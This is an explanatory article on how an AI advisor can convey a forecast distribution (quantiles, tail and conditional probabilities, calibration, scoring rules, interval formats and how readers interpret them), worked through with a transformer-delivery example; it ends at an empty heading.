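# How an AI advisor can convey a whole forecast distribution to a decision maker

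## What is a forecast distribution, and what can be asked of it?

A forecast distribution is the full set of possible values of an uncertain quantity, with the probability the forecaster gives to each. Specialists often produce such forecasts. The Bank of England's inflation report contains them (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007, *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*). According to *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014), the major weather agencies have produced them since 1992, and the United Nations issued its first official probabilistic population projections in July 2014. People who ask for advice seldom see the distribution. The advisor (a consultant, a doctor or an AI system, for example) passes on a number, a range or a few words. The reader, meaning the person or model that receives the message and forms probabilities from it, has to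 reconstruct the rest.

### One order, one distribution

Suppose a factory's main transformer has failed, and the manager asks an AI assistant how many weeks a replacement will take to arrive. The assistant gives a 20% chance to a strike at the port. With or without a strike, it models the wait as lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the wait follows the bell-shaped normal curve. The wait therefore differs from its median by a multiple, such as twice as long, and late arrivals can fall further from the median than early ones. With a strike, the median wait is 36 weeks and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.3, so the transformer has about a two-thirds chance of arriving between week 27 and week 49. Without a strike, the median is 17 weeks and the log standard deviation is 0.35, so the same two-thirds range is 12 to 24 weeks. The forecast distribution is a mixture of the two cases,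 weighted 20% for a strike and 80% for no strike.

A density plot shows the forecast distribution as a curve, and the area under the curve over any range is the probability of that range. The curve for the transformer peaks near 15 weeks, where a single week has a little under 6% of the probability, then falls slowly to the right. The strike thickens the right-hand side but doesn't create a second hump at 36 weeks, so nobody could tell from the shape that the forecast combines two quite different courses of events.

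A cumulative plot shows, for each value, the probability that the outcome is at or below it, here 74% at 26 weeks and 92% at 40. Reading the plot from a probability to a number of weeks gives the quantiles. The 10% quantile is about 11 weeks, the 50% quantile (the median) about 19, and the 90% quantile, which the wait exceeds one time in ten, about 37. An interval forecast is a range with a stated probability of containing the outcome, so 11 to 37 weeks is an 80% interval. A point forecast is a single number, such as the median or the mean. The mean here is about 22 weeks, higher than the median because the small chance of a very long wait raises it. A tail probability is the chance of an outcome beyond some extreme value. The chance of waiting more than 40 weeks is about 7.8%, and of more than 52 weeks about 2.3%.

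All of that concerns the waiting time alone. A joint distribution gives the probabilities of combinations of two or more uncertain quantities, in this case the strike and the wait:

| | 40 weeks or less | More than 40 weeks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 12.75% | 7.25% | 20% |
| No strike | 79.42% | 0.58% | 80% |
| Total | 92.17% | 7.83% | 100% |

Dividing one entry of such a table by a total gives a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing given that another is true.

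### What a decision maker may ask

People most often ask for a typical value. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the best single number depends on how much harm different errors do, so a forecaster needs either the loss function or an instruction such as "report the mean". If the harm is proportional to the square of the error, the best number is the mean, 22 weeks. If it is proportional to the size of the error, in either direction, the best number is the median, 19 weeks. If each week of unexpected delay is four times as bad as a week of having the installation crew ready too early, the best number is the 80% quantile, about 29 weeks. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) adds that in practice it is rarely clear which of these a forecaster should report.

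Other questions are about the chance of passing a threshold. For example, the factory's hired generator goes back after 26 weeks, and the chance that the transformer comes later than that is about 26%. When the threshold is far out, the question is about the tail, and the answers are the 7.8% and 2.3% given above. There is no sharp line between threshold questions and tail questions, but tail questions tend to come from people facing ruin or a lawsuit, and a message about the middle of the distribution doesn't help them much.

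A manager may also put a condition on the quantity itself, such as by asking for the chance that the wait for the transformer exceeds 52 weeks, given that it has not come after 40. Every wait beyond 52 weeks is also beyond 40, so the answer is 2.3% divided by 7.8%, or about 29%. The chance has risen from 2.3% only because 40 weeks have passed without a delivery. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of condition to the start of the Indian monsoon. In a region around 18°N where the rains had not begun by June 26, the chance of their beginning in the following week was 9% based on the historical record without a condition. Conditioning the same record on the dry weeks that farmers there had already seen raised the chance to 42%.

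A decision maker can also ask how likely an outcome is given a particular cause. If the dockers strike, the chance of more than 40 weeks is 7.25 divided by 20, or about 36%. If they don't, it is about 0.7%. The overall 7.8% averages these two cases, only one of which will happen. The condition can also be the decision maker's own choice. Raftery's university department had to decide how many funded places to offer graduate students, so he computed a separate distribution of unfilled teaching posts for each possible number of offers. With 23 offers, the chance of losing any posts was about one in three, and the department's chair chose 23.

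The reverse question is how likely a cause is, given its effect. For example, if the transformer is more than 40 weeks late and the supplier blames a strike, how likely is it that there was one? A delay that long occurs in 7.83% of cases, and 7.25% of cases have both the delay and a strike, so the probability of a strike is about 93%. People easily confuse this figure with the 36%, and the same confusion has done harm in court. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1994 English trial in which an expert witness accepted a one in 3 million likelihood that a DNA sample came from anyone but the accused. The standard figure in such evidence is the probability that a randomly chosen person would match the sample, which is different from the probability that someone else left it.

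### Why the advisor cannot know which question will matter

Sometimes the advisor knows in advance which quantile the decision maker needs. Raftery describes how the International Whaling Commission set a quota for the Inuit hunt of bowhead whales. Its scientific committee had a distribution for the number of whales that hunters could take in a year without shrinking the stock. The members agreed to hold the risk of overshooting that number to 5%, so the 5% quantile became the forecast, and policymakers largely ignored the rest of the distribution.

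An advisor rarely knows in advance exactly what a decision maker needs from a forecast. *Uncertainty in Decision Making*, a National Academies study of American weather forecasts, found that the decisions based on those forecasts were too numerous and variable for it to specify what each user needs. Raftery distinguishes five kinds of user from his own five projects. Some want one best number, some want a general sense of the uncertainty, some ask whether a change is out of the ordinary, some want to keep a risk below a limit, and a few can put a value on every outcome. Even these few cannot always say in advance what they want, and Raftery suspects that most people do not know their own trade-offs and would refuse to state them when they involve weighing money against lives.

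The right action at a given probability also differs from person to person. Suppose renting a standby transformer costs $50,000 and prevents the whole loss from a wait of more than 40 weeks. A factory that would lose $1 million should rent if the chance of such a wait exceeds 5%, so it should rent at 7.8%. A factory that would lose $400,000 should rent only if the chance exceeds 12.5%, so it should not rent at 7.8%. An advisor who knows neither loss cannot replace the 7.8% with "rent" or "don't rent" without misleading one of them. Aitken and colleagues make this argument for the 38 million farmers who received their forecasts in 2025. A 30% chance that the first rains are a false start may be too high for a family that lives off its crop but tolerable for one with a wage earner in town. They prove that a well-calibrated probability forecast leads to better outcomes than a yes-or-no message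 derived from it, assuming farmers understand the probability, and they used focus groups to work on the wording.

An AI assistant talking with one manager has an advantage over a ministry writing to millions, because it can ask what the forecast is for. But asking helps only with the purposes the manager has in mind that day. The manager may later forward the message to an insurer or a finance director, or a strike ballot may be called a month later. Events like these can raise unanticipated questions, which are questions the advisor did not know would be asked when it wrote the message. The value of information, which is how much a piece of information raises the expected payoff of someone who uses it perfectly, shows how much such a question can matter. If the factory with $1 million at stake could learn whether there will be a strike before deciding, it would rent only if there will be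 one, and its expected cost would fall from $50,000 to about $16,000. The news is worth about $34,000 to the factory, but only if it can work out the 36% and the 0.7%.

### Calibration and scoring

These answers can be no more reliable than the distribution they come from. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. In an example from *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023), it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. If an assistant gives each of 1,000 transformer orders a 7.8% chance of taking more than 40 weeks, about 78 should take that long. If 150 do, the assistant understates delays. A single order is almost no evidence either way. A whole distribution should be calibrated at every quantile, so a tenth of outcomes should fall below the 10% quantile, half below the median, and so on. Current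 AI systems are not well calibrated by default. *QuantSightBench* (2026) reports that studies repeatedly find language models overconfident, though mostly in tests with discrete answers, and Aitken and colleagues found one of their AI weather models overconfident until they corrected it statistically.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast informative. One assistant might give every order a probability of 7.8%, while another learns each time whether there is a strike and gives 36% if there is and 0.7% if there isn't. Both are calibrated, but only the second gives the manager any information about the order at hand. Gneiting and colleagues therefore ask for forecasts that are as sharp, meaning as concentrated, as possible while staying calibrated.

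A proper scoring rule rewards both qualities. It scores probability forecasts so that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probabilities. The oldest is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. An assistant that estimates a 20% chance of a strike and reports 20% expects a penalty of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. Reporting 10% or 30% raises the expected penalty to 0.17, and reporting zero raises it to 0.20. Many rules that seem natural lack this property. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the example of the linear score, which is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, with high scores better.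 Under that rule, the same assistant would average 0.68 by reporting 20% and 0.80 by reporting zero, so it would score better by denying the risk. The Brier score also separates the two calibrated assistants of the last paragraph, with an average penalty of 0.072 for the one that always gives 7.8% and 0.052 for the one that uses information about strikes.

For a quantity such as weeks, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain it as the Brier score for "at or below x", added up over every threshold x:

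CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F is the forecaster's stated cumulative probability, y is the outcome, and the second term is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The score is in weeks, and for a point forecast it equals the size of the error. If the transformer distribution is right, stating all of it gives an expected CRPS of about 5.7 weeks, compared with 7.9 for stating only the median. *OpenEstimate (2025)* uses this score to grade distributions stated by language models.

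Choosing a scoring rule still involves a guess about the user. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank the same two imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. Gneiting and Raftery trace such differences to the weight each rule gives to different decisions. The Brier score weights every ratio of cost to loss equally, including the two factories' 5% and 12.5%. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, puts far more weight on ratios close to 0 or 1, where the rare disasters are. Kleinberg and colleagues prove, for yes-or-no events, that doing well on one chosen rule does not guarantee good results for every user, whereas calibrated forecasts leave every user, in the long run, at least about as well off as the historical frequency alone would. Their proof assumes that users treat each probability as correct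 and act on it perfectly, which human readers do not always do.

### The formats available

van der Bles and colleagues rank nine ways of expressing uncertainty by precision, from a full distribution down to a flat denial that any uncertainty exists. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, draw a simpler line for AI predictions, between the full distribution and statistics that summarise it. The table lists the formats that an advisor could use for the transformer.

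| Format | For the transformer |
|---|---|
| Point forecast | "About 19 weeks" |
| Range without a probability | "11 to 37 weeks" |
| Interval forecast | "An 80% chance of 11 to 37 weeks" |
| Set of quantiles | 10%: 11 weeks; 50%: 19; 90%: 37 |
| Threshold or tail probability | "A 7.8% chance of more than 40 weeks" |
| Natural frequencies (counts within one imagined group) | "Of 100 such orders, 20 meet a strike, and 7 of those 20 take more than 40 weeks" |
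| Words, with or without a fixed numerical meaning | "More than 40 weeks is unlikely" |
| Density plot | A curve with its peak near 15 weeks and a long right side |
| Cumulative plot | A rising curve through 74% at 26 weeks and 92% at 40 |
| Quantile dotplot (equally likely dots that a reader can count) | 20 dots along a scale of weeks, each worth 5% |
| Hypothetical outcome plot (an animation of random draws) | One possible arrival week after another |
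| Fan chart (a line over time inside shaded bands of stated probability) | The supplier's typical delivery time, month by month |
| Scenarios (courses of events with their outcomes, with or without probabilities) | "Strike, 20%: about 36 weeks. No strike, 80%: about 17" |
| The model itself | The two lognormal curves and the 20%, or a program that draws from them |

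## What is lost when a distribution is summarised?

A decision maker can get a wrong answer from a message about a forecast either because the right answer didn't follow from the message or because they missed it. We can tell these cases apart by imagining an ideal reader, who works out everything that follows from the message and then takes the best action given what it knows. If this reader can't answer a question from the message, nobody can. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) use such a reader in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* to measure the most a chart could help, and their method works just as well for a sentence or a table.

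### The decision problem

A decision problem, as Wu and colleagues set it up, starts with a state, which is the fact that matters, such as whether the transformer takes more than 40 weeks. The decision maker chooses among actions, such as renting a standby transformer or doing without, and a payoff attaches a number to each pair of action and state. Before choosing, the decision maker sees a signal, which here is the advisor's message. The ideal reader knows in advance how often each signal goes with each state. When a signal arrives, it updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and picks the action a with the highest expected payoff:

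expected payoff of a = Σ p(y) × u(a, y)

The sum runs over every possible value y of the forecast quantity. The decision maker supplies the payoffs u, and the advisor supplies only the forecast distribution p. If the advisor passes on all of p, the decision maker can therefore compute the sum for any u, including payoffs that neither of them has thought of yet. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that no other message about the probabilities is more informative to a reader who has no other information.

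This holds only if the payoff depends on nothing uncertain besides the forecast quantity and the reader knows nothing relevant that the advisor doesn't. Hullman and colleagues point out that the second condition often fails for doctors, who notice things in a patient that aren't in the model's data. A factory manager may likewise know from a cousin at the port that the strike is off. The manager can't work out from the distribution of waiting times alone how to revise the 7.8% chance of a wait of more than 40 weeks.

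Information never has negative value for the ideal reader, who can always ignore a useless signal. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows that the value of information can only grow when the same reader faces an additional decision. An advisor who trims a forecast to fit one decision may therefore discard information the reader needs for the next one.

### Salting a car park

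Wu and colleagues illustrate the framework with a manager who must decide whether to salt a car park before a cold night. Failing to salt before a freeze costs 100, salting on a night that stays above freezing costs 10, and the other two combinations cost nothing. The low temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 5°C every night and a standard deviation that is equally likely to be 2, 3, 4 or 5°C.

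| Standard deviation | Chance of freezing | Expected cost without salt | Expected cost with salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.62% | 0.62 | 9.94 |
| 3°C | 4.78% | 4.78 | 9.52 |
| 4°C | 10.56% | 10.56 | 8.94 |
| 5°C | 15.87% | 15.87 | 8.41 |

Salting is worthwhile when the chance of freezing is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Wu and colleagues round this to 10%, which doesn't change the decision on any of the four nights in the table.

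If the advisor reports only the mean, the message is "5°C" every night. The ideal reader learns nothing from it, relies on the average freezing chance of 7.96% and never salts, for an expected payoff of −7.96. If the advisor also reports the spread, the reader salts on nights when the spread is 4°C or 5°C, and the expected payoff rises to −5.69. The value of information is the difference, 2.27. Wu and colleagues define a format's information loss as the share of this value that the format loses. The loss is 100% for the mean alone and zero for a 95% interval, a shaded gradient or a hypothetical outcome plot.

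The mean does so badly because it is the same in every forecast. If the spread were always 3°C and the mean varied, reporting only the mean would lose nothing. In a bus-arrival experiment that Wu and colleagues re-analysed, every distribution had a different mean, so the ideal reader could identify the whole distribution from its mean. But the ideal reader knows every forecast the advisor might have made, and somebody asking an AI assistant about one transformer does not.

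The loss also depends on who reads the summary. Suppose the advisor knows the manager's costs and sends one word, "salt" on the 4°C and 5°C nights and "don't" on the others. The manager still gets −5.69, the same as with the full forecast. But an unsalted freeze costs the hospital next door 400, so it should salt whenever the chance of a freeze exceeds 2.4%, which means every night except the 2°C ones. "Don't" covers nights with chances of 0.62% and 4.78%, or 2.7% on average, so the hospital has to salt every night, as it would have with no message. Its expected cost is 9.20, which the full forecast would have cut to 7.34.

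### Which summaries are enough for which decisions

The statistician David Blackwell found a way to compare signals without choosing a payoff. Blurring a signal without using the true state, by rounding it, merging some of its values or adding noise, produces a garbling of the original. Blackwell's 1953 theorem, which *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) restates, is that signal B is a garbling of signal A exactly when every ideal decision maker does at least as well with A as with B in every decision problem. Any summary of a forecast is a garbling of the full distribution, so an ideal decision maker can never do better with the summary.

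However, many pairs of summaries cannot be ranked until somebody specifies a decision. For example, "a 26% chance of more than 26 weeks" cannot be computed from "a 7.8% chance of more than 40 weeks", or vice versa. A manager worried about returning the hired generator needs the first figure, while one considering a standby transformer needs the second.

*Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) proves that a representation is enough for a given loss exactly when it determines the number that minimises the expected loss. For squared error, that number is the mean, so any message from which the reader can recover the mean is enough.

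An advisor often knows roughly what kind of decision is coming but not the exact payoffs. *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions* (Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shop that sells an item for $1 and buys it at a wholesale price that changes daily. Stocking one more unit raises expected profit if the chance of selling it, in percent, exceeds the wholesale price in cents. The shop should stock up to the 80% quantile of demand when the price is 20 cents, but only up to the 30% quantile when it is 70 cents, so it needs more than one quantile as the price changes.

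Gopalan and colleagues work out how many numbers an advisor has to supply for a whole family of losses. If the loss is the fourth power of the error, four numbers are enough: the averages of y, y², y³ and y⁴. For a quantity on a scale from 0 to 1 and any loss without jumps or very steep slopes, the advisor can divide the scale into 1/ε equal bins and give the probability of each. The reader can then choose an action whose expected loss is within about ε of the lowest possible, and in general a much shorter list would not be enough. If the loss is also convex (each further unit of error costs at least as much as the one before), roughly 1/ε^(2/3) numbers are enough. For an accuracy of 1%, leaving constants aside, that is about 20 numbers instead of 100.

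These results don't cover deadlines, because the loss jumps at the deadline. A reader who knows only the probability of a wait of 24 to 28 weeks can't tell how much of that probability falls after week 26, the generator's return date.

### When an interval is enough

In the car park example, an interval loses no information because the ideal reader knows that the curve is normal. When the standard deviation is 4°C, the 95% interval runs from about −2.8°C to 12.8°C. Its midpoint is the mean, 5°C, and half its width is 1.96 standard deviations, so the reader can recover the 4°C and then calculate the 10.56% chance of a temperature below 0°C. Two numbers are enough to determine a normal or lognormal curve.

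The transformer forecast is skewed, but a reader given only its 80% interval, 11 to 37 weeks, has to guess its shape. Under the forecast, the chance of more than 52 weeks is 2.3% and the chance of more than 26 weeks is 26%. A reader who fits a normal curve to the interval gets about 0.3% and 42%. A reader who fits a lognormal curve gets much closer, with about 2.3% and 30%, although the forecast is a mixture of two lognormals. Adding "with a long tail on the late side" to the interval could therefore make the reader's estimates much more accurate.

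The 80% interval loses even more information when the forecast has two peaks. Suppose the transformer will come on one of two equally likely ships, one due around week 13 and the other around week 35, each with a standard deviation of two weeks. The 80% interval is again 11 to 37 weeks, but the chance of arrival between weeks 18 and 30 is now under 1%, compared with about 36% in the original forecast, and the chance of more than 52 weeks is practically zero. The mean doesn't reveal the gap between the peaks either. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) gives an example in which an even chance of 1 or 4 and an even chance of 2 or 3 both have a mean of 2.5.

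Hullman and colleagues list several ways that people might act on an interval when they don't know the distribution's shape. One is to treat every value in the range as equally likely, which for a range of 11 to 37 weeks puts the chance of more than 40 weeks at zero. Another is to prepare for the worst case in the range, here 37 weeks, which also ignores the longer delays.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, derive a rule that also guards against outcomes outside the range. Each action's score starts with its worst loss inside the range. If the worst loss outside is larger, the rule adds the difference multiplied by the probability of falling outside. The decision maker then chooses the action with the lowest score. For the factory that would lose $400,000 from a wait of more than 40 weeks, doing without the standby transformer scores 0 + 0.2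 × $400,000 = $80,000. Renting scores $50,000, so the factory rents. Under the full distribution, the expected loss without renting is only about $31,000. The factory pays about $19,000 more than it should, on average, because the interval didn't show how little of the remaining 20% probability lay beyond week 40.

Ranges are enough for one kind of decision maker: someone who wants the best result they can secure with a stated probability, an aim known in finance as value at risk. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proves that a suitable set of outcomes contains all the information such a person needs. But the forecaster has to design the set around that person's payoffs, and the aim is an odd one for rare disasters. Someone who wants the best result that holds 80% of the time would not rent a standby transformer even if a long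 delay cost $100 million.

### Why a chart of one quantity cannot reveal a cause

A reader who gets the full distribution of the waiting time avoids all of these losses but still can't answer questions about causes. In the original forecast, a strike raises the chance of waiting more than 40 weeks to 36%. Suppose instead that strikes make no difference to this supplier, and that trouble at the factory that makes the transformers produces the same spread of waiting times. The chance of waiting more than 40 weeks would then be 7.8% with or without a strike. The density plot, the cumulative plot and every quantile would be the same in both cases.

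Adding "there is a 20% chance of a strike" to the 7.83% chance of a long delay doesn't tell the reader how the two are related. The chance of a long delay given a strike could be anything from zero, if no long delay happened with a strike, to 39% (7.83 divided by 20), if every long delay did. The chance of a strike given a long delay could be anything from 0 to 100%. If strikes don't affect the delay, advance news of one is worth nothing, rather than $34,000, to the factory with $1 million at stake.

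A list of separate distributions for several quantities has the same weakness as a chart. However exact the list is, it is consistent with many joint distributions. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) gives the example of a container in which 70% of the objects are black and the rest white, while 60% are spheres and the rest cylinders. A bet pays 540 if a randomly chosen object is a white sphere and loses 50 if it isn't. If all the white objects are spheres, the bet gains 127 on average. If none are, it always loses 50.

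*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows how the same gap can spoil an AI system's recommendation. In its example, a service suggests two films to a user who belongs to one of two types, and it succeeds if the user likes at least one. Two of the available films each have a 62% chance of pleasing the user, and two others each have a 50% chance. A service that assesses each film separately picks the 62% pair, and more than one time in ten the user likes neither. But each 50% film almost certainly pleases a different type of user and bores the other, so suggesting both almost never fails. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) finds the same problem in trained networks. Clear differences between methods appeared once they were tested on joint predictions of ten outcomes, and the methods that did better on that test also made better decisions. Good forecasts of single quantities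 are therefore weak evidence that an AI system can answer conditional questions.

### Forecasts for decision makers the advisor has never met

So far we have assumed that the ideal reader is right to trust the advisor's distribution. No real advisor has perfect probabilities, so theorists have asked how imperfect they can be and still be safe to act on.

For yes-or-no events, calibration alone gives decision makers two benefits, which Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) call "no surprises" and "no regrets" in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*. "No surprises" means that people who act on calibrated forecasts lose, on average, what the forecasts led them to expect. "No regrets" means that no other way of turning the stated probabilities into actions would have served them better. Both hold for any loss function, but they assume a decision maker who cares about the average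 loss over many forecasts and has no information besides the forecast.

A delivery time in weeks has dozens of possible outcomes, which makes the theory harder. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a forecaster can do well on each outcome separately and still serve some users badly. Full calibration would prevent this. It requires that, among all orders given the same forecast distribution, the actual waits follow that distribution. But Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, note that the data needed for full calibration grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

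Decision calibration is a proposed substitute for full calibration. It considers users who have at most K actions to choose from and follow a rule that picks the best-looking action under the forecast. A forecaster is decision calibrated if, for every combination of loss and such a rule, the average loss is the same with outcomes drawn from the forecasts as with the outcomes that actually happened. Users then know in advance how much they will lose on average, and they could not do better by borrowing the decision rule of somebody with different losses. The data required grow only polynomially with K and the number of outcomes.

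Zhao and colleagues tested their correction on a network that sorts skin lesions into seven categories, using 500 random loss functions and three actions. The correction narrowed the gap between predicted and actual loss and raised accuracy by 0.4 points. Its guarantee assumes few actions, bounded losses and a user who relies on the forecast alone. Deciding whether to rent easily meets the limit on actions, but choosing one of 52 weeks for the installation crew may involve too many. The guarantee holds on average over a population, so it does not cover any single order.

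A later paper, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024), shows that decision calibration can require too much computation even when there is enough data. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) consider a cautious user who prepares for the worst reality consistent with the forecaster's guarantee. If that guarantee is decision calibration, the user's best policy is to act as if the forecast were correct. One forecaster can offer this guarantee to many users, provided that it has calibrated for each user's decision problem and that they all maximise expected payoff. If the guarantee is weaker, a cautious user should act on a more pessimistic distribution than the forecast.

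*Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) makes the forecast of the user's own payoff reliable but does not ensure that the user's action is the best one.

For quantities on a continuous scale, *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (2024) finds that calibration at every quantile is often enough to estimate correctly what a decision will be worth. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) gives a limit on how often the actual loss can exceed the expected loss, but only for losses that only rise or only fall as the outcome rises. This includes the cost of running a hired generator but not the cost of booking a crew, because the crew can be too early or too late.

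Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues study the most that any user could gain by reinterpreting a forecaster's probabilities. They find that no finite amount of data is enough to measure this maximum gain if the reinterpretation may take any form, but that it can be measured if the reinterpretation must never reverse the order of two probabilities. An AI company could therefore test whether its assistant systematically exaggerates or understates risks, but it could not certify from data that the assistant serves every conceivable user.

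These theorems hold for any forecaster, including an AI system. But they concern the forecast itself, and an assistant gives a person only a message about it. An inequality in Wen and colleagues limits how much a decision can suffer as a result. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, d, which is how much worse the reader's reconstructed distribution scores than the advisor's, in expectation, under the logarithmic score. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on what the distribution covers, acting on the reconstruction instead of the advisor's distribution lowers the expected payoff by at most √(2d), whatever the decision. This makes d a natural quantity to train an assistant on.

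The bound can be very loose. If a reader reconstructs the 7.8% as 5.7%, the bound allows a loss of up to about $86,000 for the factory with $1 million at stake. The actual loss is zero, because the factory should rent at either figure.

### Belief loss and optimisation loss

People do worse than the ideal reader even when a message contains everything they need. Wu and colleagues divide this shortfall into belief loss, which comes from not telling different forecasts apart, and optimisation loss, which comes from telling them apart but not turning that knowledge into the right probabilities or action.

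To measure belief loss and optimisation loss, an experimenter records each person's answers and looks up how often it froze after each answer. The experimenter then computes the payoff that the ideal reader would get from seeing only those answers. Belief loss is the best possible payoff minus this payoff, and optimisation loss is this payoff minus the person's actual payoff. Wu and colleagues express both as shares of the value of information.

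Suppose Ann sees the four car-park forecasts with their spreads and puts the chances of freezing at 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. These are all too high, but each forecast gets a different number, so an ideal reader who knew her habits could recover the true chances, and her belief loss is zero. Acting on her own numbers, she salts on three of the four kinds of night at an expected cost of 6.88, which is an optimisation loss of 52%. Bob answers 8% every time and never salts. That is a sensible decision given his belief, so his optimisation loss is zero, but he has learned nothing from the spread and his belief loss is 100%. A better chart might help Bob, while Ann needs help calibrating her probabilities or a reminder of whether to salt at each width.

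The split fails if the experimenter records only whether people salted. It freezes on 10.4% of the nights when Ann salts, which is above the 9% threshold, so the ideal reader, seeing only her decisions, would salt on the same nights she did. Her whole 52% would then count as belief loss, even though she told the forecasts apart perfectly. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest asking people for their probabilities or giving them a finer range of actions.

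## What do people infer from a single number or a range?

A person who reads "about 19 weeks" or "11 to 37 weeks" has to guess the rest of the distribution, and their answer to any later question depends on that guess.

### A single number

People expect some error in a point forecast, at least when it concerns the weather. In *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, Joslyn and Savelli (2021) review experiments from their own laboratory and others. People who saw only a predicted temperature expected it to be somewhat wrong, and they correctly expected larger errors for days further ahead. In one experiment, Savelli and Joslyn asked people for the highest and lowest temperatures that would not surprise them. Those who had only the point forecast gave a wider range, and so expected more uncertainty, than those who also had an 80% interval.

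These readers had seen weather forecasts go wrong all their lives. Few factory managers have ordered more than one or two transformers, and people may expect too little uncertainty in quantities they know less well. The Bank of England found that half the public saw little uncertainty in a point forecast. An AI assistant that writes "about 19 weeks" can't count on the manager to infer a sensible spread around that number.

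### Rainfall in four towns

In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, Rinne and Mazzocco (2013) gave 200 psychology students interval forecasts and then asked about ranges that the forecasts had not mentioned, which came close to testing unanticipated questions. Each student read about four fictitious towns. For one town, the sheet gave an average annual rainfall of 30 inches and a 95% chance that a given year's rainfall would be within 12 inches of the average. The other three intervals had probabilities of 90%, 75% and 60%, and reached about 10, 7 and 5 inches on either side of the average. All four implied nearly the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of about 6 inches, but the sheet did not describe its shape.

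The students then estimated the chance that next year's rainfall would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. The right answers are about 38%, 68% and 86%, whichever interval a student had read. Rinne and Mazzocco asked for intuitive answers in less than 15 to 20 seconds, to discourage calculation. They left out six students who gave incomplete or incoherent answers, such as a higher chance for a narrower range, and analysed the other 194.

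On average, students judged the chances well after reading the 60% and 75% intervals. After reading the 90% and 95% intervals, they gave chances that were too low, especially for the 6-inch and 9-inch ranges. With the 95% interval, they put the chance of being within 6 inches of the average at about 58% instead of 68%. Reading an interval close to the range they were judging didn't help. The 90% interval reaches 10 inches from the average, yet students judged the 9-inch range better after reading intervals that reached only 5 or 7 inches.

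Rinne and Mazzocco also worked out what shape each student seemed to have in mind. They fitted three curves to each set of three answers: a normal curve, a curve with a sharper peak, and a flat curve, where all values within its limits are equally likely. The table shows how many students' answers each curve fitted best.

| Interval the students read | Normal | Sharper peak | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
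| 60% | 79 | 83 | 32 |
| 75% | 78 | 68 | 48 |
| 90% | 54 | 55 | 85 |
| 95% | 38 | 62 | 94 |

The averages hide large errors in opposite directions. Among students who had read the 95% interval, those whose answers looked flat put the chance of being within 3 inches at about 23%, while those whose answers were sharply peaked put it at about 58%.

Rinne and Mazzocco attribute the problem to how far the ends of a wide interval lie from the average. At 12 inches from the average, the normal curve is already close to zero, so trimming the range from 12 inches to 10 on each side removes a sixth of its width but only about 5 percentage points of probability. People have little experience of outcomes that rare, and many seem to assume that half the width has half the probability. If probability were strictly proportional to width within the 95% interval, the three ranges would get 24%, 48% and 71%.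 The 94 students with flat-looking answers averaged about 23%, 48% and 76%.

Students who were good at mathematics also made this mistake. Those with higher scores on a ten-question test made slightly smaller errors overall but gave flat-looking answers more often. After reading the 95% interval, 35 of the 67 top scorers gave such answers, compared with 13 of the 37 lowest scorers. Rinne and Mazzocco suggest that people who are comfortable with calculation naturally reason by proportion. Having taken a statistics course made no measurable difference.

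The experiment is weaker evidence about extreme outcomes, because even the widest range in the questions leaves out the most unusual 14% of years. The fitted curves suggest that readers would err in both directions. For the 95% interval, the flat curves ended about 12 inches from the average, so they put the chance of a year at least 18 inches from the average at zero. The normal curves for the same interval were too wide, with a standard deviation of 7.8 inches, and put that chance at about 2%, compared with the correct figure of about 0.3%.

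Three answers are very few for fitting a curve, and Rinne and Mazzocco warn that all three shapes usually fitted well, so many students could have ended up in a different column of the table. Each student also saw all four intervals, and some may have assumed that their answers should differ. A manager deciding on a purchase would presumably think for longer than 20 seconds, but the extra time would help little if they spent it reasoning by proportion.

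### The shapes that readers imagine

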